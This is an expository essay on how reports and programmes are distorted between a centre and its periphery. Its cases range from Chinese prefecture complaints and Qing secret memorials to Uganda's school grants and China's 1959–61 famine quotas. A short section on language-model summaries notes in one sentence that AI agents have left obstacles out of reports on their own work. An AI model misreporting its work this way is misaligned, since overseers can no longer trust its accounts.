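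The province could have found what was missing without a leak, because about 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. But reading everything takes time. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that it would take 2,080 hours of work to find three years of strikes in posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Provincial officials relied on the summary instead. In Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China's anti-corruption drive*, Pan observes that even with computers to mine the data "there is still someone writing a report", which gives that person a chance to slant it. The department mostly left things out rather than falsifying them, so its superiors had little to punish.

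These emails come from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen could not see phone calls or conversations. The department was not responsible for checking whether the complaints were true. Pan and Chen estimate that between 20% and 83% of Chinese prefectures have a similar pattern of career incentives, a range too wide to show how typical J. Prefecture was. But the weakness they found could exist anywhere, because a digital complaint channel fails if the people complained about control whether complaints are passed on. An aid agency that let a contractor run the hotline for complaints about that contractor would have the same problem.

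### Checking growth from space

Researchers can detect distortion by comparing reports with a measure that no official in the chain produces. Satellites record the brightness of each country's lights at night, which tends to increase as the economy grows. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with these readings. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported a larger increase in GDP than democracies did. Differences in economic structure or access to electricity did not explain the gap, and it was larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 3% might be reported as about 4%.

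This pattern across many countries does not prove that any particular government cheated, or show who exaggerated. A ruler may know the true figure and deceive foreigners, or his subordinates may have deceived him, as Chinese officials did with their grain reports in 1959. Satellites can check only claims about things that leave a visible trace, so they may show that a town has grown but not that its police beat people.

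### Letters for the emperor alone

Before satellites, a ruler who distrusted the hierarchy could arrange for people to report to him directly. Routine reports to a Qing emperor went through several offices, so his rivals might read them before he did. The Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1662 to 1722, gave trusted servants small locked boxes for confidential letters, known as secret memorials. Only the sender and the emperor had keys. The emperor wrote comments on the letters and returned them in the locked boxes. His successor, Yongzheng, extended the privilege to senior provincial officials and encouraged them to report on one another, as well as on the weather and disasters.

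In theory, this made hiding anything risky. Up to three senior officials in a province would know about a flood, and any of them could win favour by telling the emperor first. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024) tested whether officials did so in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*. They compared the surviving letters with local histories, which scholars in each area compiled without central censorship. The histories record 6,898 disasters between 1723 and 1909. For 3,775 of these, about 55%, the researchers found no report to the emperor, although he had ordered officials to report every disaster. One emperor found locusts inside the Forbidden City while his ministers insisted there was no locust plague.

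A simple model in the paper shows why officials might stay silent. Suppose two officials each gain 10 if they both hide a disaster and get away with it, and nothing if the emperor finds out by other means. An official who informs on a silent colleague gains 7. If they deal with each other only once, neither gains by breaking the silence as long as the chance of discovery is below 30%, because hiding the disaster is then worth more than 7 on average.

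An official with a career ahead of him has more to lose by informing, because later colleagues will not cooperate with someone known for it. Even a small chance that a confidential channel leaks can therefore sustain a good deal of concealment. In one of the paper's examples, where an informer's identity has a 15% chance of leaking, concealment can last until the chance of discovery reaches about 46% in the first year of a posting and 39% in the second.

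Officials who reported wrongdoing had reason to fear worse than a bad reputation. Li Yuchang, a candidate for county magistrate, discovered that officials had concealed a disaster and embezzled money, and local authorities murdered him before he could report it. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Cao Xibao, who was demoted after he accused a retainer of the powerful minister Heshen. The boxes were also less private than they looked. From the reign of the Qianlong emperor, Yongzheng's successor, several people knew what each letter contained, because members of the Grand Council helped answer the letters and junior officials copied them out.

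The records fit this account. Each extra year before the officials' next assessment, after which they might move on, raised the probability of concealment by 2.5 percentage points. Miao and colleagues found more concealment when the emperor especially trusted one of the officials, and when the Grand Council had a say in appointments. Concealment was about 20 percentage points less common where the imperial censors, who inspected and reported on other officials, were active. It was also less common when a disaster struck several provinces, since officials elsewhere might mention it. These last two findings suggest that the private channel worked better when officials expected the emperor to hear the news from someone else.

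Some of the 55% may have innocent explanations. Some disasters were probably too small to bother an emperor with, and a keyword search can miss a letter. The authors tested for minor disasters and other explanations and still found signs of collusion. They also found that famine and rebellion were somewhat more common after a cover-up, but this may be because officials were quicker to hide the disasters they had handled worst. The figure also doesn't show that the boxes were useless, since emperors might have heard even less without them.

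The Chinese Communist Party also relies on reports passed up level by level, and it too has added ways to bypass them, including petition offices, surprise visits and apps for reporting corruption to Beijing. Pan and Chen cite research finding that Weibo posts linking named officials to corruption predicted later charges by the central authorities, so some complaints seem to reach the centre. But the monitoring system Beijing was building when they wrote would extend down only to prefectures, leaving out the counties and townships that deal most with the public.

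After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China's central government spent 730 million yuan on a system that let hospitals report cases to it directly. According to Miao and colleagues (2024), the system went unused during COVID-19. They mention this only in passing, but it fits their argument that a direct reporting channel helps little if people are afraid to use it.

### When a language model writes the summary

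Organisations can now use language models to summarise reports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made the findings sound more general than they were, even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. A model that summarised field reports in the same way might describe two broken pumps as an unreliable water supply across the district, or leave out the one village where the problem was a theft.

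Repeated processing adds to the distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), by Amr Mohamed and colleagues, describes a version of Bartlett's experiment in which language models repeatedly translated a text into another language and back. Errors built up along the chain of translations, at a rate that depended on the languages and the chain's complexity. Tighter instructions to the models reduced the errors.

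Both studies tested models that are now out of date, and neither used reports from a periphery. Newer models may lose much less at each step, but a team of AI agents can have far more steps than a ministry. If each step keeps 99% of what it receives, about 82% of the original is left after twenty steps.

Greater accuracy would not have solved the problem in J. Prefecture, because the propaganda department could have told a language model to leave out unproven accusations against the prefecture. AI agents have also left obstacles out of reports on their own work. Computers make it easy to keep every original complaint alongside the summary, so that an outsider can check a sample and see what was left out. But someone still has to check, and most of the original complaints in J. Prefecture were already public.

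## How local elites take over distant programmes

Even a centre that receives honest reports has to hand out money, food or land through people in the periphery, who may keep it or give it to their friends. A bribed clerk breaks the rules in one case, but local capture can keep a whole programme serving powerful local people for years while its paperwork stays in order.

### What intermediaries know and what they gain

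A distant government seldom knows which families are poor or who farms which field. Finding out would take officials in every village, so rulers have often relied on people who already know. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013) explain in *Chiefs*, their study of Sierra Leone, that British colonial governments in Africa kept existing rulers in place to maintain order cheaply, a system known as indirect rule. Lord Lugard, who set out the system in a 1922 manual, wrote that chiefs "must work for the stipends and positions they enjoy". The chiefs worked for the colonial government, and residents had little say in how well they did their jobs.

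British rule also weakened older checks on chiefs. Before Britain declared a protectorate over the interior of Sierra Leone in 1896, people in a dispute with their chief could appeal to a neighbouring chief. Afterwards, the local paramount chief was the highest authority in civil disputes, and such appeals carried less weight.

Local elections might restore a check of this kind, but they might also hand a programme to whoever dominates the district. James Madison made the second argument in the 1780s, and it is still a common objection to decentralisation. Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), built a model to find out when it holds.

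In their model, two parties compete for votes. Informed voters judge the parties partly by their policies, while campaign spending sways the rest. The rich are the best informed, and some of them fund the parties in return for favourable policies. Each party ends up choosing policy as if one person's welfare counted for more than another's. A poor person's weight is simply the share of poor people who are informed. A rich person's weight is

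α + ℓχG

where α is the share of rich people who are informed, ℓ is the share who contribute, χ is the power of campaign money, which grows with the number of uninformed voters, and G is the party's chance of winning.

Suppose a district is 70% poor, 20% middle-income and 10% rich, and that 20% of the poor, 50% of the middle-income group and 90% of the rich are informed. Then 67% of voters are uninformed. If χ equals that share, half the rich contribute and the parties are evenly matched, a rich person's weight is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.5, or about 1.07. A poor person's weight is 0.2, so the rich person counts for about five times as much. If one party is certain to win, the ratio rises to about six. If the parties were evenly matched but 80% of the poor were informed, χ would fall to 0.25 and the ratio to about 1.2.

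Bardhan and Mookherjee argue that local government is easier to capture than national government, as Madison thought, where voters know less about local politics than national politics or where the rich find it easier to organise locally. But local elections can also be harder to predict than national ones, which gives contributors less reason to invest in the favourite and may reduce local capture. Decentralisation also tends to increase capture in very unequal districts and reduce it in more equal ones. They conclude that only evidence from particular places can settle the question, and cite a schooling programme in Bangladesh in which the failures to reach the poor were less severe at the local level.

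The model assumes contested elections, which many outlying regions lack. Without such elections, residents have to rely on finding out what they are owed and protesting if it does not arrive.

### Uganda's missing school grants

In the early 1990s Uganda's government paid a grant for each primary-school pupil to cover textbooks, chalk and other non-wage costs. The money went through district offices. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, measured how much of it reached the schools, using a 1996 survey of 250 of the country's roughly 8,500 government primary schools.

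The researchers compared central government records with school records. Cheque records showed that the central government had released well over 90% of the money, and district accounts confirmed that it had reached the districts. The districts kept no reliable record of what they passed on, but most schools kept reliable records of what they received, because parents paid for most of primary education and demanded accounts. The schools did not send these records to any authority, so they had little to gain by falsifying them. When a school had received supplies instead of cash, the researchers valued the supplies at market prices.

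Between 1991 and 1995, schools received on average 13% of the grant. The share had risen to 22% by 1995, but over the whole period most schools got nothing. Reinikka and Svensson found no sign that district officials had spent the rest on other services, and no district returned unspent funds. Some of the missing money was probably stolen. Anecdotal evidence suggests that more of it paid for political campaigns, patronage and allowances for councillors. On the day a grant arrived, local politicians and well-connected citizens would meet district officials to decide how to use it.

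Schools in better-off communities lost less of their grants. Most of the variation was between schools in the same district, so differences in honesty between districts could not fully explain it. Reinikka and Svensson model the grant as something schools and officials bargain over. Suppose a school is owed 100, and checking the amount and protesting would cost parents 20, with an even chance of recovering whatever is missing. If the official hands over 60, protesting would gain parents 20 on average, which only covers its cost, so he can safely keep 40. If parents cannot afford the 20, he can keep everything.

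This made the spending regressive, although nobody could have known it from the budget. Schools in poor communities received little or nothing, yet a World Bank analysis of budget figures had found that the poorest fifth of households benefited from primary education about as much as the richest fifth.

Later surveys found that 57% of similar funds went missing in Tanzania and 49% in Ghana. In Zambia, a grant that entitled every school to a fixed amount mostly arrived, but schools received only about a quarter of the money that district offices could allocate as they chose. School officials in Zambia understood the fixed grant well, whereas most Ugandan parents and teachers had not known about theirs.

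### What the newspapers changed

After the survey, Uganda's government began publishing its monthly transfers to each district in national newspapers and their local-language editions. Parents and head teachers could then compare what the district had received with what reached the school. Reinikka and Svensson's *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (2005) reports the results of a second survey. The average school received 24% of what it was due in 1995 and 82% in 2001, and the median rose from zero to 82%. About 30% of schools still received less than two-thirds of what they were due.

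Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper seller to separate the newspapers' effect from everything else that had changed. Head teachers closer to a seller knew more about the grant's formula and timing, and better-informed schools gained more.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, showed that the government and donors made many other changes around the time the figures were published. The story had become famous in development circles as proof that publishing a few figures could nearly eliminate corruption. The government had previously sent each district a lump sum covering 24 grants, with no duty to account for the school money. By 2001 it was paying separate grants into separate bank accounts. It abolished school fees in 1997, which drew national attention to school funding, and it commissioned audits. Donors made their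 money conditional on better monitoring, and one condition was that three-quarters of schools receive at least half of their non-wage allocation.

Schools without newspaper access also improved a great deal. Hubbard reports that the share received rose about 14 percentage points more in schools with access than in those without, while the average across all schools rose by 58 points. The newspapers may have helped both groups, since officials could not always tell which schools had seen the figures. Reinikka and Svensson estimated that the campaign, including such spillovers, explained nearly 75% of the improvement. Svensson later told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that estimate.

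Enrolment and the payment per pupil had also both roughly doubled, so the total grant was much larger. Officials were taking a much smaller share of it, but Hubbard estimates that the amount diverted fell by only 12% after inflation. Although the larger share reaching schools still mattered for pupils, the money going to district politicians had fallen by less than their share had.

Kuecken and Valfort (2018), in *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that the campaign reduced capture. The effect persisted when they allowed for differences in communities' ability and incentive to claim the money after fees ended. They could not confirm the original claim that pupils also learned more. The campaign probably did reduce capture, but by an unknown amount, since the country's government and donors were also trying to reduce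 capture.

Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related grant for school buildings, which found that disclosure worked only where people were literate and assertive enough to act on the information, and that officials could buy off very poor communities. Another report found that high-status head teachers were still misappropriating money, often together with district officials.

### Chiefs without rivals

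In Sierra Leone, researchers can study what happens when residents cannot easily challenge the person in charge. Paramount chiefs there collect taxes, settle disputes and control access to land. A council made up mostly of local notables elects them for life, and only members of the "ruling families" that the British recognised can stand. Each of the 149 chiefdoms has between one and 12 such families.

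Acemoglu and colleagues used the number of families as a measure of competition. Where there are several, a candidate has to win over more interests, and the family of a chief who governs badly is more likely to lose the office to a rival family when he dies. No official list exists, so in 2011 researchers interviewed elders and members of the families to reconstruct each chiefdom's history. In chiefdoms with fewer families, a few of them had indeed held the office for more of the time.

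More prosperous places might have had more families to begin with, but the histories suggest that the number often depended on accidents, such as whether a chief had a male heir or how many leaders a war party had. The number was also unrelated to colonial tax assessments from around 1900, although usable figures survive for only 87 chiefdoms.

The researchers compared the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families, which average 1.8, with the quarter that have the most, which average 7.7. Their estimates imply the following differences:

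| Outcome | Difference with more ruling families |
|---|---|
| Literacy | About 7 percentage points higher |
| Work outside farming | 2.3 points higher, where the average is about 11% |
| Moderate or severe anaemia in young children | 13 points lower |

Land may be part of the reason. In chiefdoms with more families, households were less likely to need a chief's permission to farm their plots, and people born elsewhere were more likely to have the right to sell land. A farmer has less reason to improve a field that the chief can take away at will.

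In surveys, people under unchecked chiefs were more likely to say that the country needed more respect for authority and that only older people were mature enough to lead. They also went to more community meetings, joined more local groups and did more unpaid communal work. Political scientists often take such activity as a sign that citizens can hold leaders to account.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the chiefs had captured these groups as well. A chief can use a meeting to give instructions, and a family that depends on him for land has good reason to attend. People who have spent years winning his favour may not want his power reduced. When the researchers asked one paramount chief whether he could influence how people voted, he said "if I say left they go left, if I say right they go right".

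If residents had organised to defend themselves against a powerful chief, that would not explain why they also expressed more respect for authority. The surveys cannot show directly why people answered as they did, and the capture explanation relies on anthropologists' accounts of village politics. If it is right, an aid agency that judges its local partners by meeting attendance or satisfaction surveys could record its best results where capture is worst.

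### Taking over an automated programme

By 2023 Mookherjee was more doubtful about local control. *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes* (Mookherjee, 2023) says that corruption, elite capture and clientelism have undermined local control, and suggests using information technology to monitor local officials or to move decisions back to the centre. Zambia's fixed grant gives some support to centralising decisions, since the money arrived more reliably when districts could not choose the amount.

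An automated system can apply its rules perfectly and still serve local elites, because people in the periphery supply its data and keep it running. These people could divert a ration or cash programme at any of the following points without changing the code.

| What they control | How they could use it | What headquarters would see |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment list | Add relatives or invented people and leave out rivals | A complete list |
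| Labels | Record a landowner as landless | A poor household that qualifies |
| Device | Keep the fingerprint scanner in the headman's house | Valid scans, and some people who never came |
| Connectivity | Declare the network down on delivery day and hand out food from a paper list | A technical fault |
| Exception procedure | Approve excuses and manual overrides for friends | Authorised exceptions |
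| Maintenance contract | Use an engineer's access to alter records | Routine updates |

People put false names on lists long before computers. When Uganda cleaned up its teacher payroll, it found that 20% of salaries in 1993 had gone to teachers who did not exist. Interference with devices also has a precedent in pollution monitoring, where officials have tampered with the instruments.

An experiment in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, shows how exceptions and labels can make a monitoring machine ineffective even when nobody has tampered with it. Nurses at rural health centres were often absent. In 2006 the charity Seva Mandir installed password-protected machines that stamped the time and date on a register. Each nurse had to stamp and sign the register three times a day. The district health administration agreed to dock the pay of nurses who missed more than half of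 the monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did it again.

Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, compared randomly chosen centres with and without the scheme, using unannounced visits. These are the results for centres with a single nurse, whom Seva Mandir monitored on Mondays:

| Period | Nurse present on Mondays, with machine | Nurse present on Mondays, without machine |
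|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The machines still showed who had turned up, but supervisors in the health service decided whether a missed day counted as an absence. A nurse could claim an "exempt day" for a meeting or survey, and her supervisors were supposed to check the claim. Over time they let nurses claim more and more of these days. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over penalties for absence will quickly undermine them.

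The supervisors need not have been corrupt. *Deal with the Devil*, a study of another attendance scheme at Indian health centres, found that officials at every level were reluctant to act on better data because they feared conflict with staff. Their reluctance had some basis, since monitored centres found it harder to hire new nurses. Udaipur could not simply have abolished exemptions either, because nurses did have to attend meetings and immunisation drives. A ration system without exceptions would turn away everyone whose fingerprints the scanner could not read. Every such system therefore needs someone who can override it, and local elites have a strong interest in who that person is.

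In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, insiders captured a ration programme through the people who maintained its database. Ration shops used machines to match customers' fingerprints to the Aadhaar numbers of registered beneficiaries. According to The Quint, a whistleblower said that supply inspectors gave their logins to privately hired computer operators, who had not gone through formal recruitment and had no training in handling such data. The operators replaced a beneficiary's Aadhaar number with someone else's. That person's fingerprint then matched the record, and the machine approved the grain. *Aadhaar helps track UP PDS scamsters* (Times of India, 2018) reports that officials later restored the original details. Anyone who checked the list afterwards would therefore have found the right names.

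A minister told India's upper house of parliament that Uttar Pradesh had recorded 187,635 illegal transactions in July 2018 and that police had registered 517 cases, according to Rajya Sabha's *Pilferage of PDS ration* (2019). The state government valued the diverted grain at 300 million rupees and said at least 950 shop owners were involved, according to NDTV's *UP Government Admits PDS Scam. Rs 30-Crore Worth Grain Diverted* (2018).

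Because the thieves used their own fingerprints, they left better evidence than a shopkeeper's false paper ledger would have, but acting on it still took years. By May 2025 investigators had resolved 110 of 134 pending cases in three parts of the state and recommended disciplinary action against district officials, according to Free Press Journal's *UP Ration Scam* (2025). A fingerprint identifies the person at the scanner but doesn't show who arranged the swap. In a case reported by Verdictum, one shop's records showed that three Aadhaar numbers had been used in place of those of 697 cardholders. In 2025 the court held that the shop's owner was entitled to argue that she had not done this.

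## What is lost without press, courts and representation

The ration fraud in Uttar Pradesh was corrected slowly, and even that depended on a whistleblower, the press, parliament and the courts. Without them, the thieves could have continued for as long as it was profitable.

The harm an error does depends partly on the delay before anyone responds and partly on the strength of the response. Suppose a faulty rule does the same harm every month until officials respond, d months later, and that they then remove a share k of the remaining harm each month. The months after the delay cost 1 − k, (1 − k)² and so on, which add up to (1 − k)/k. The total, counted in months of the original harm, is

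d + (1 − k)/k

| Delay before the response | Share of remaining harm removed each month | Total harm, in months at the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 2 |
| 24 months | 50% | 25 |
| 1 month | 4% | 25 |
| Any | 0% | No limit |

A weak response that starts promptly can allow as much harm as a strong one that starts two years late. The formula leaves out harm that causes further harm, such as hunger that leaves farmers too weak to plant, so it understates the harm from delay in a famine.

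### When the capital is far away

Americans have long suspected that officials in remote state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, get away with more because fewer people are watching. Campante and Do (2014) tested this in the 48 mainland states in *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability and Corruption*. They measured a capital's isolation as the average logarithm of its distance from each county, weighted by county population. A score of 0 means that everyone lives next to the State House, and 1 means that everyone lives as far away as possible. They measured corruption by the number of federal corruption convictions per head between 1976 and 2002. Federal prosecutors bring these cases, so lax state prosecutors are less likely to make a corrupt state look clean.

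States whose capitals were one standard deviation more isolated had about 0.75 standard deviations more corruption, after controlling for other factors known to be associated with corruption. Carson City, Nevada, became more isolated by roughly one standard deviation between 1920 and 2000.

Corruption might itself cause isolation, if dishonest politicians chose remote capitals or drove people away from them. To test for this, Campante and Do used each state's geographical centre, which has no obvious effect of its own on corruption. States often put their capitals near the middle so that no region would be too far away, so a state whose people live far from its middle tends to have an isolated capital. The isolation predicted by this geography was still associated with more corruption. Because the capital might have influenced where people settled, they also replaced the spread of population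 with the spread of good farmland. The results were similar, although farmland was a weaker predictor of isolation.

They also checked whether states with isolated capitals had more crime in general or more eager federal prosecutors. If so, these states should also have had more federal drug cases, but they did not. The isolation of a state's largest city made no difference, so the pattern seems specific to capitals.

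The likely explanation is that people pay less attention to a distant capital. Across 436 newspapers, those with readers closer to the capital covered state politics more. In a 1998 survey in California, Georgia and Illinois, about two-thirds of people could name a candidate for governor. Those who lived farther from the capital were about 8 percentage points less likely to be able to name one, although they followed public affairs in general just as closely. Counties twice as far from the capital had turnout about 1.5 points lower in elections for governor, where average turnout was about 45%. The gap was much smaller when a presidential election brought people to the polls anyway.

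Campante and Do found that campaign contributions were about 30% higher for each standard deviation of a state capital's isolation. Some of the people who argued over where to put the capitals had hoped that a remote one would be safer from special interests. The finding fits Bardhan and Mookherjee's assumption that money has more influence when fewer voters are informed. States with isolated capitals also spent a smaller share of their budgets on education, welfare and health.

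With only 48 states, a few unusual ones can sway the results. The link between isolation and corruption held when Campante and Do left out one region at a time, but their finding that isolated states get less newspaper coverage overall was sensitive to leaving out South Dakota and Delaware. State officials made up only about 10% of those convicted, but a narrower count of state officials gave a similar result.

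All these states had courts, elections and a federal government that could prosecute their officials. Campante, Do and Guimaraes (2013) compared countries in *Isolated Capital Cities and Misgovernance* and found that autocracies with isolated capitals tended to have worse government, but found no such link in established democracies. They suggest that the threat of rebellion is the main restraint on autocrats, and that this threat is weaker when most people live far from the capital. Causation may run both ways, because rulers who share little of their wealth have more reason to keep the capital far from the population.

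### Newspapers and relief in India

India's elected state governments run disaster relief, so researchers can compare how strongly they respond to similar shocks. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess studied 16 states from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much more food a state distributed when its harvest fell, and how much more it spent on relief when floods damaged crops. They tested whether the response was larger when more people read newspapers, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country.

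A state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1% more food when the harvest fell by 10%, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. The average state produced about 218 kilograms of grain per person a year and distributed about 20, so even the larger increase replaced less than half a kilogram of a 22-kilogram shortfall. People must have relied on stores, markets or other help for the rest.

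Besley and Burgess explain the pattern with a model of three kinds of politician. An altruist always helps, a selfish politician never does, and an opportunist helps only if it wins votes. Newspapers affect only the opportunist, by telling voters outside the disaster area whether he helped. In this model, an opportunist who is certain to win or lose the next election does nothing, however many people read newspapers. Consistent with this, states with higher turnout and closer competition between parties responded more. A state's income made no detectable difference to its response.

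Places with more newspaper readers may also have more education or civic organisation, which could produce the same pattern. But the pattern held only for newspapers in local languages, not for those in English and Hindi, which cover more national news. Besley and Burgess also found that circulation was lower where political parties owned more of the titles, and that circulation predicted from ownership was still associated with a stronger government response. Growing literacy in local languages could explain part of the result, but the evidence that local news had some effect is fairly strong, as is the evidence that publishing Uganda's school grants did.

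### Sen's claim about famine

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make that effort. India was his main example. Its last substantial famine, in Bengal, came under British rule four years before independence, according to ThePrint.

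Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests Sen's claim against the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which struck an Indian state with an elected government. He points out that Sen's argument rests partly on assumptions about what motivates people. Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". Sen's defenders could save the claim by raising that number or by saying that the press was not free enough.

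Daniel (2005), in the blog post *Sen on famines and democracy*, compares Sen's claim to the slogan that no two countries with a McDonald's have ever fought a war. He names Kenya as the only African country to have avoided famine since independence, although it had not been a democracy. This suggests that other things also prevent famine, and that democracies may have more of them. It does not contradict Sen, who never said that only democracies could prevent famine.

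Sen also accepted that India's democracy had done much less to reduce everyday malnutrition than to prevent famine. A famine is sudden and easy to photograph, whereas ordinary hunger is spread across isolated villages and rarely makes the news. India's free press reported Santoshi Kumari's case only after she died. Sen's claim is most plausible for disasters large enough to threaten a government.

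### China's grain quotas

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) blame much of the famine on the formula that set how much grain each place had to give up.

By the late 1950s the state controlled food production and distribution. It banned private grain markets and private stores, and stopped peasants from moving away. After each autumn harvest, villages delivered a quota and lived on the rest. Planners aimed to take all the grain beyond what a place needed for food and seed, so fertile places gave up a larger share. They set quotas in advance from past harvests. Because the government often took more than a year to verify a harvest, quotas in practice relied on figures at least two years old.

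Such a formula can starve the people living on the best farmland. In an invented example, two districts have equal populations, and planners think each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. They set each district's quota per person at its normal harvest per person minus 200 kilograms, and then both harvests fall by a quarter.

| Kilograms per person | Fertile district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
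| Normal harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Quota | 200 | 40 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 200 | 200 |
| Harvest after a 25% fall | 300 | 180 |
| Left to eat under the old quotas | 100 | 140 |
| Left to eat if planners change the quotas to 180 and 60 | 120 | 120 |

If people need 110 kilograms to survive, the fertile district starves, although the two districts have an average of 120. The adjusted quotas would have saved everyone and still sent the cities as much grain as before. Under fixed quotas, what people have left to eat is

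planned consumption − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

so every kilogram by which planners overestimate the harvest comes out of the villagers' food. The same percentage fall costs a fertile district more kilograms, which is why it suffers more. People calculated these quotas without computers, but the problem is a form of distribution shift, because a rule based on good years kept running in bad ones.

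China's figures fit this pattern. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of about 2,329 calories a day. That is almost three times the 804 calories, averaged over adults and children, that the paper estimates were needed to prevent famine deaths. The 804 figure is open to question because scientists have little direct evidence on how much food people need to stay alive. But the rural average was also above the 1,871 calories that Meng and colleagues estimate for heavy labour and healthy child development. Since millions starved, the food must have been very unevenly distributed.

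Death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple shortage. Officials falsified harvest figures at the time, so Meng and colleagues reconstructed harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors born in each county around the famine years. Within provinces, counties with better growing conditions also had fewer survivors born during the famine.

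Meng and colleagues then estimated how many people would have died if quotas had matched actual harvests. They attributed between 32% and 43% of the famine deaths to inflexible quotas, depending on what else they allowed for. They couldn't separate the effect of taking too much grain from the effect of sending it back too late. The estimate also comes from only 19 provinces and assumes that the cities could have managed with somewhat less grain.

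The planners had a reason to keep the quotas rigid. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to win favour. Adjusting quotas to each new report would have rewarded lying, while fixing them in advance gave officials less to gain from it. But a fixed quota also stayed the same when officials truthfully reported a failed harvest.

### Ambition, exports and quotas

Other researchers put more weight on officials' ambitions. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) attributed about 17% of the excess death rate to provincial leaders' political rank, a figure that Meng and colleagues give as about 16%. Kung and Chen argued that career ambition, more than ideology, led these officials to take too much grain. The *Expression of Concern* (2023) from the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warns that possible errors make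 the core findings unreliable and reports that, according to Kung and Chen, the original data are unavailable.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method and also found that a leader's rank in the party affected how much grain his province took. Ambition probably made the famine worse, but the estimate of 16% or 17% is too uncertain to compare with the estimate for inflexible quotas.

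The centre also set grain yield targets based on each county's location, all of which seem to have been unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (2019) compares counties near the lines where the targets changed and estimates that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960.

In *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li (2019) collected county death rates and estimated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if particular conditions had been the same as in 1957.

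| What stays as in 1957 | Reduction in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest taken | 61% |
| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Procurement policy (how quotas responded to harvests and exports) | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

These figures add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap. Someone who starved in 1960 might have survived with either a better harvest or a smaller quota. The 27% for procurement policy is not directly comparable with Meng and colleagues' 32–43%, because it measures the effect of returning to the less rigid policy of 1957, not of adopting a fully flexible one. Both studies still find that the rule for collecting grain caused a very large number of deaths.

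Kasahara and Li also found that exports caused fewer deaths in counties close to a railway or with more Communist Party members. They think provincial governments could check reports of hunger more easily there and take less grain. So the same dictatorship seems to have corrected its mistakes somewhat better in places with better links to the authorities.

### The two-year delay

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) examined how long China's central government took to respond. In 1958 local officials competed to report miraculous harvests, and Shandong province claimed about four times its actual output. National leaders worried about having too much grain and reduced the area planted. In 1959, as harvests collapsed, China exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain.

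Fan and colleagues inferred what Chinese officials knew about the famine from how they moved grain. Provincial leaders controlled how much grain went back to hungry villages, and as early as 1959 they sent more to the places where the famine was worse. The central government controlled transfers between provinces, and it did not systematically favour the worst-hit ones until 1961. The researchers conclude that provincial leaders knew about the famine roughly two years before central government leaders understood its extent.

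The centre's transfers do not necessarily show what it knew. According to Meng and colleagues, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959. Mao removed him from office, and that autumn's quotas did not reflect his warning. China had no independent newspaper to repeat the warning and no opposition party that could gain from it.

Fan and colleagues estimate that more than four million people died in 1959 and more than ten million in 1960. In 1961, when national relief began, about two million died, although rural people had less food on average than in the previous two years. This suggests that relief on the same scale a year or two earlier could have saved millions. The comparison may overstate the effect of relief, however, because many of the old people and young children most at risk had already died.

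### When the centre wants extraction

Mao's government did not set out to starve the countryside, so accurate news could in principle have changed its policy. King Leopold II of Belgium, however, ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 as his personal possession, and the purpose of his government there was to extract ivory and rubber. Leopold never went to the colony, and Belgium's parliament had no authority over it. His agents and the companies he granted land to forced villagers to gather wild rubber. They took hostages and killed people who brought too little.

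The Free State did monitor its soldiers. Adam Hochschild's history *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) describes how officers who suspected soldiers of wasting ammunition on hunting demanded a severed hand for each bullet fired. Some soldiers went hunting anyway and cut hands from living people to account for the bullets. Leopold also appointed a commission of missionaries in 1896 to report abuses, but none of them worked in the main rubber districts. More accurate reports to the king would probably have achieved little, since his income came from the forced labour.

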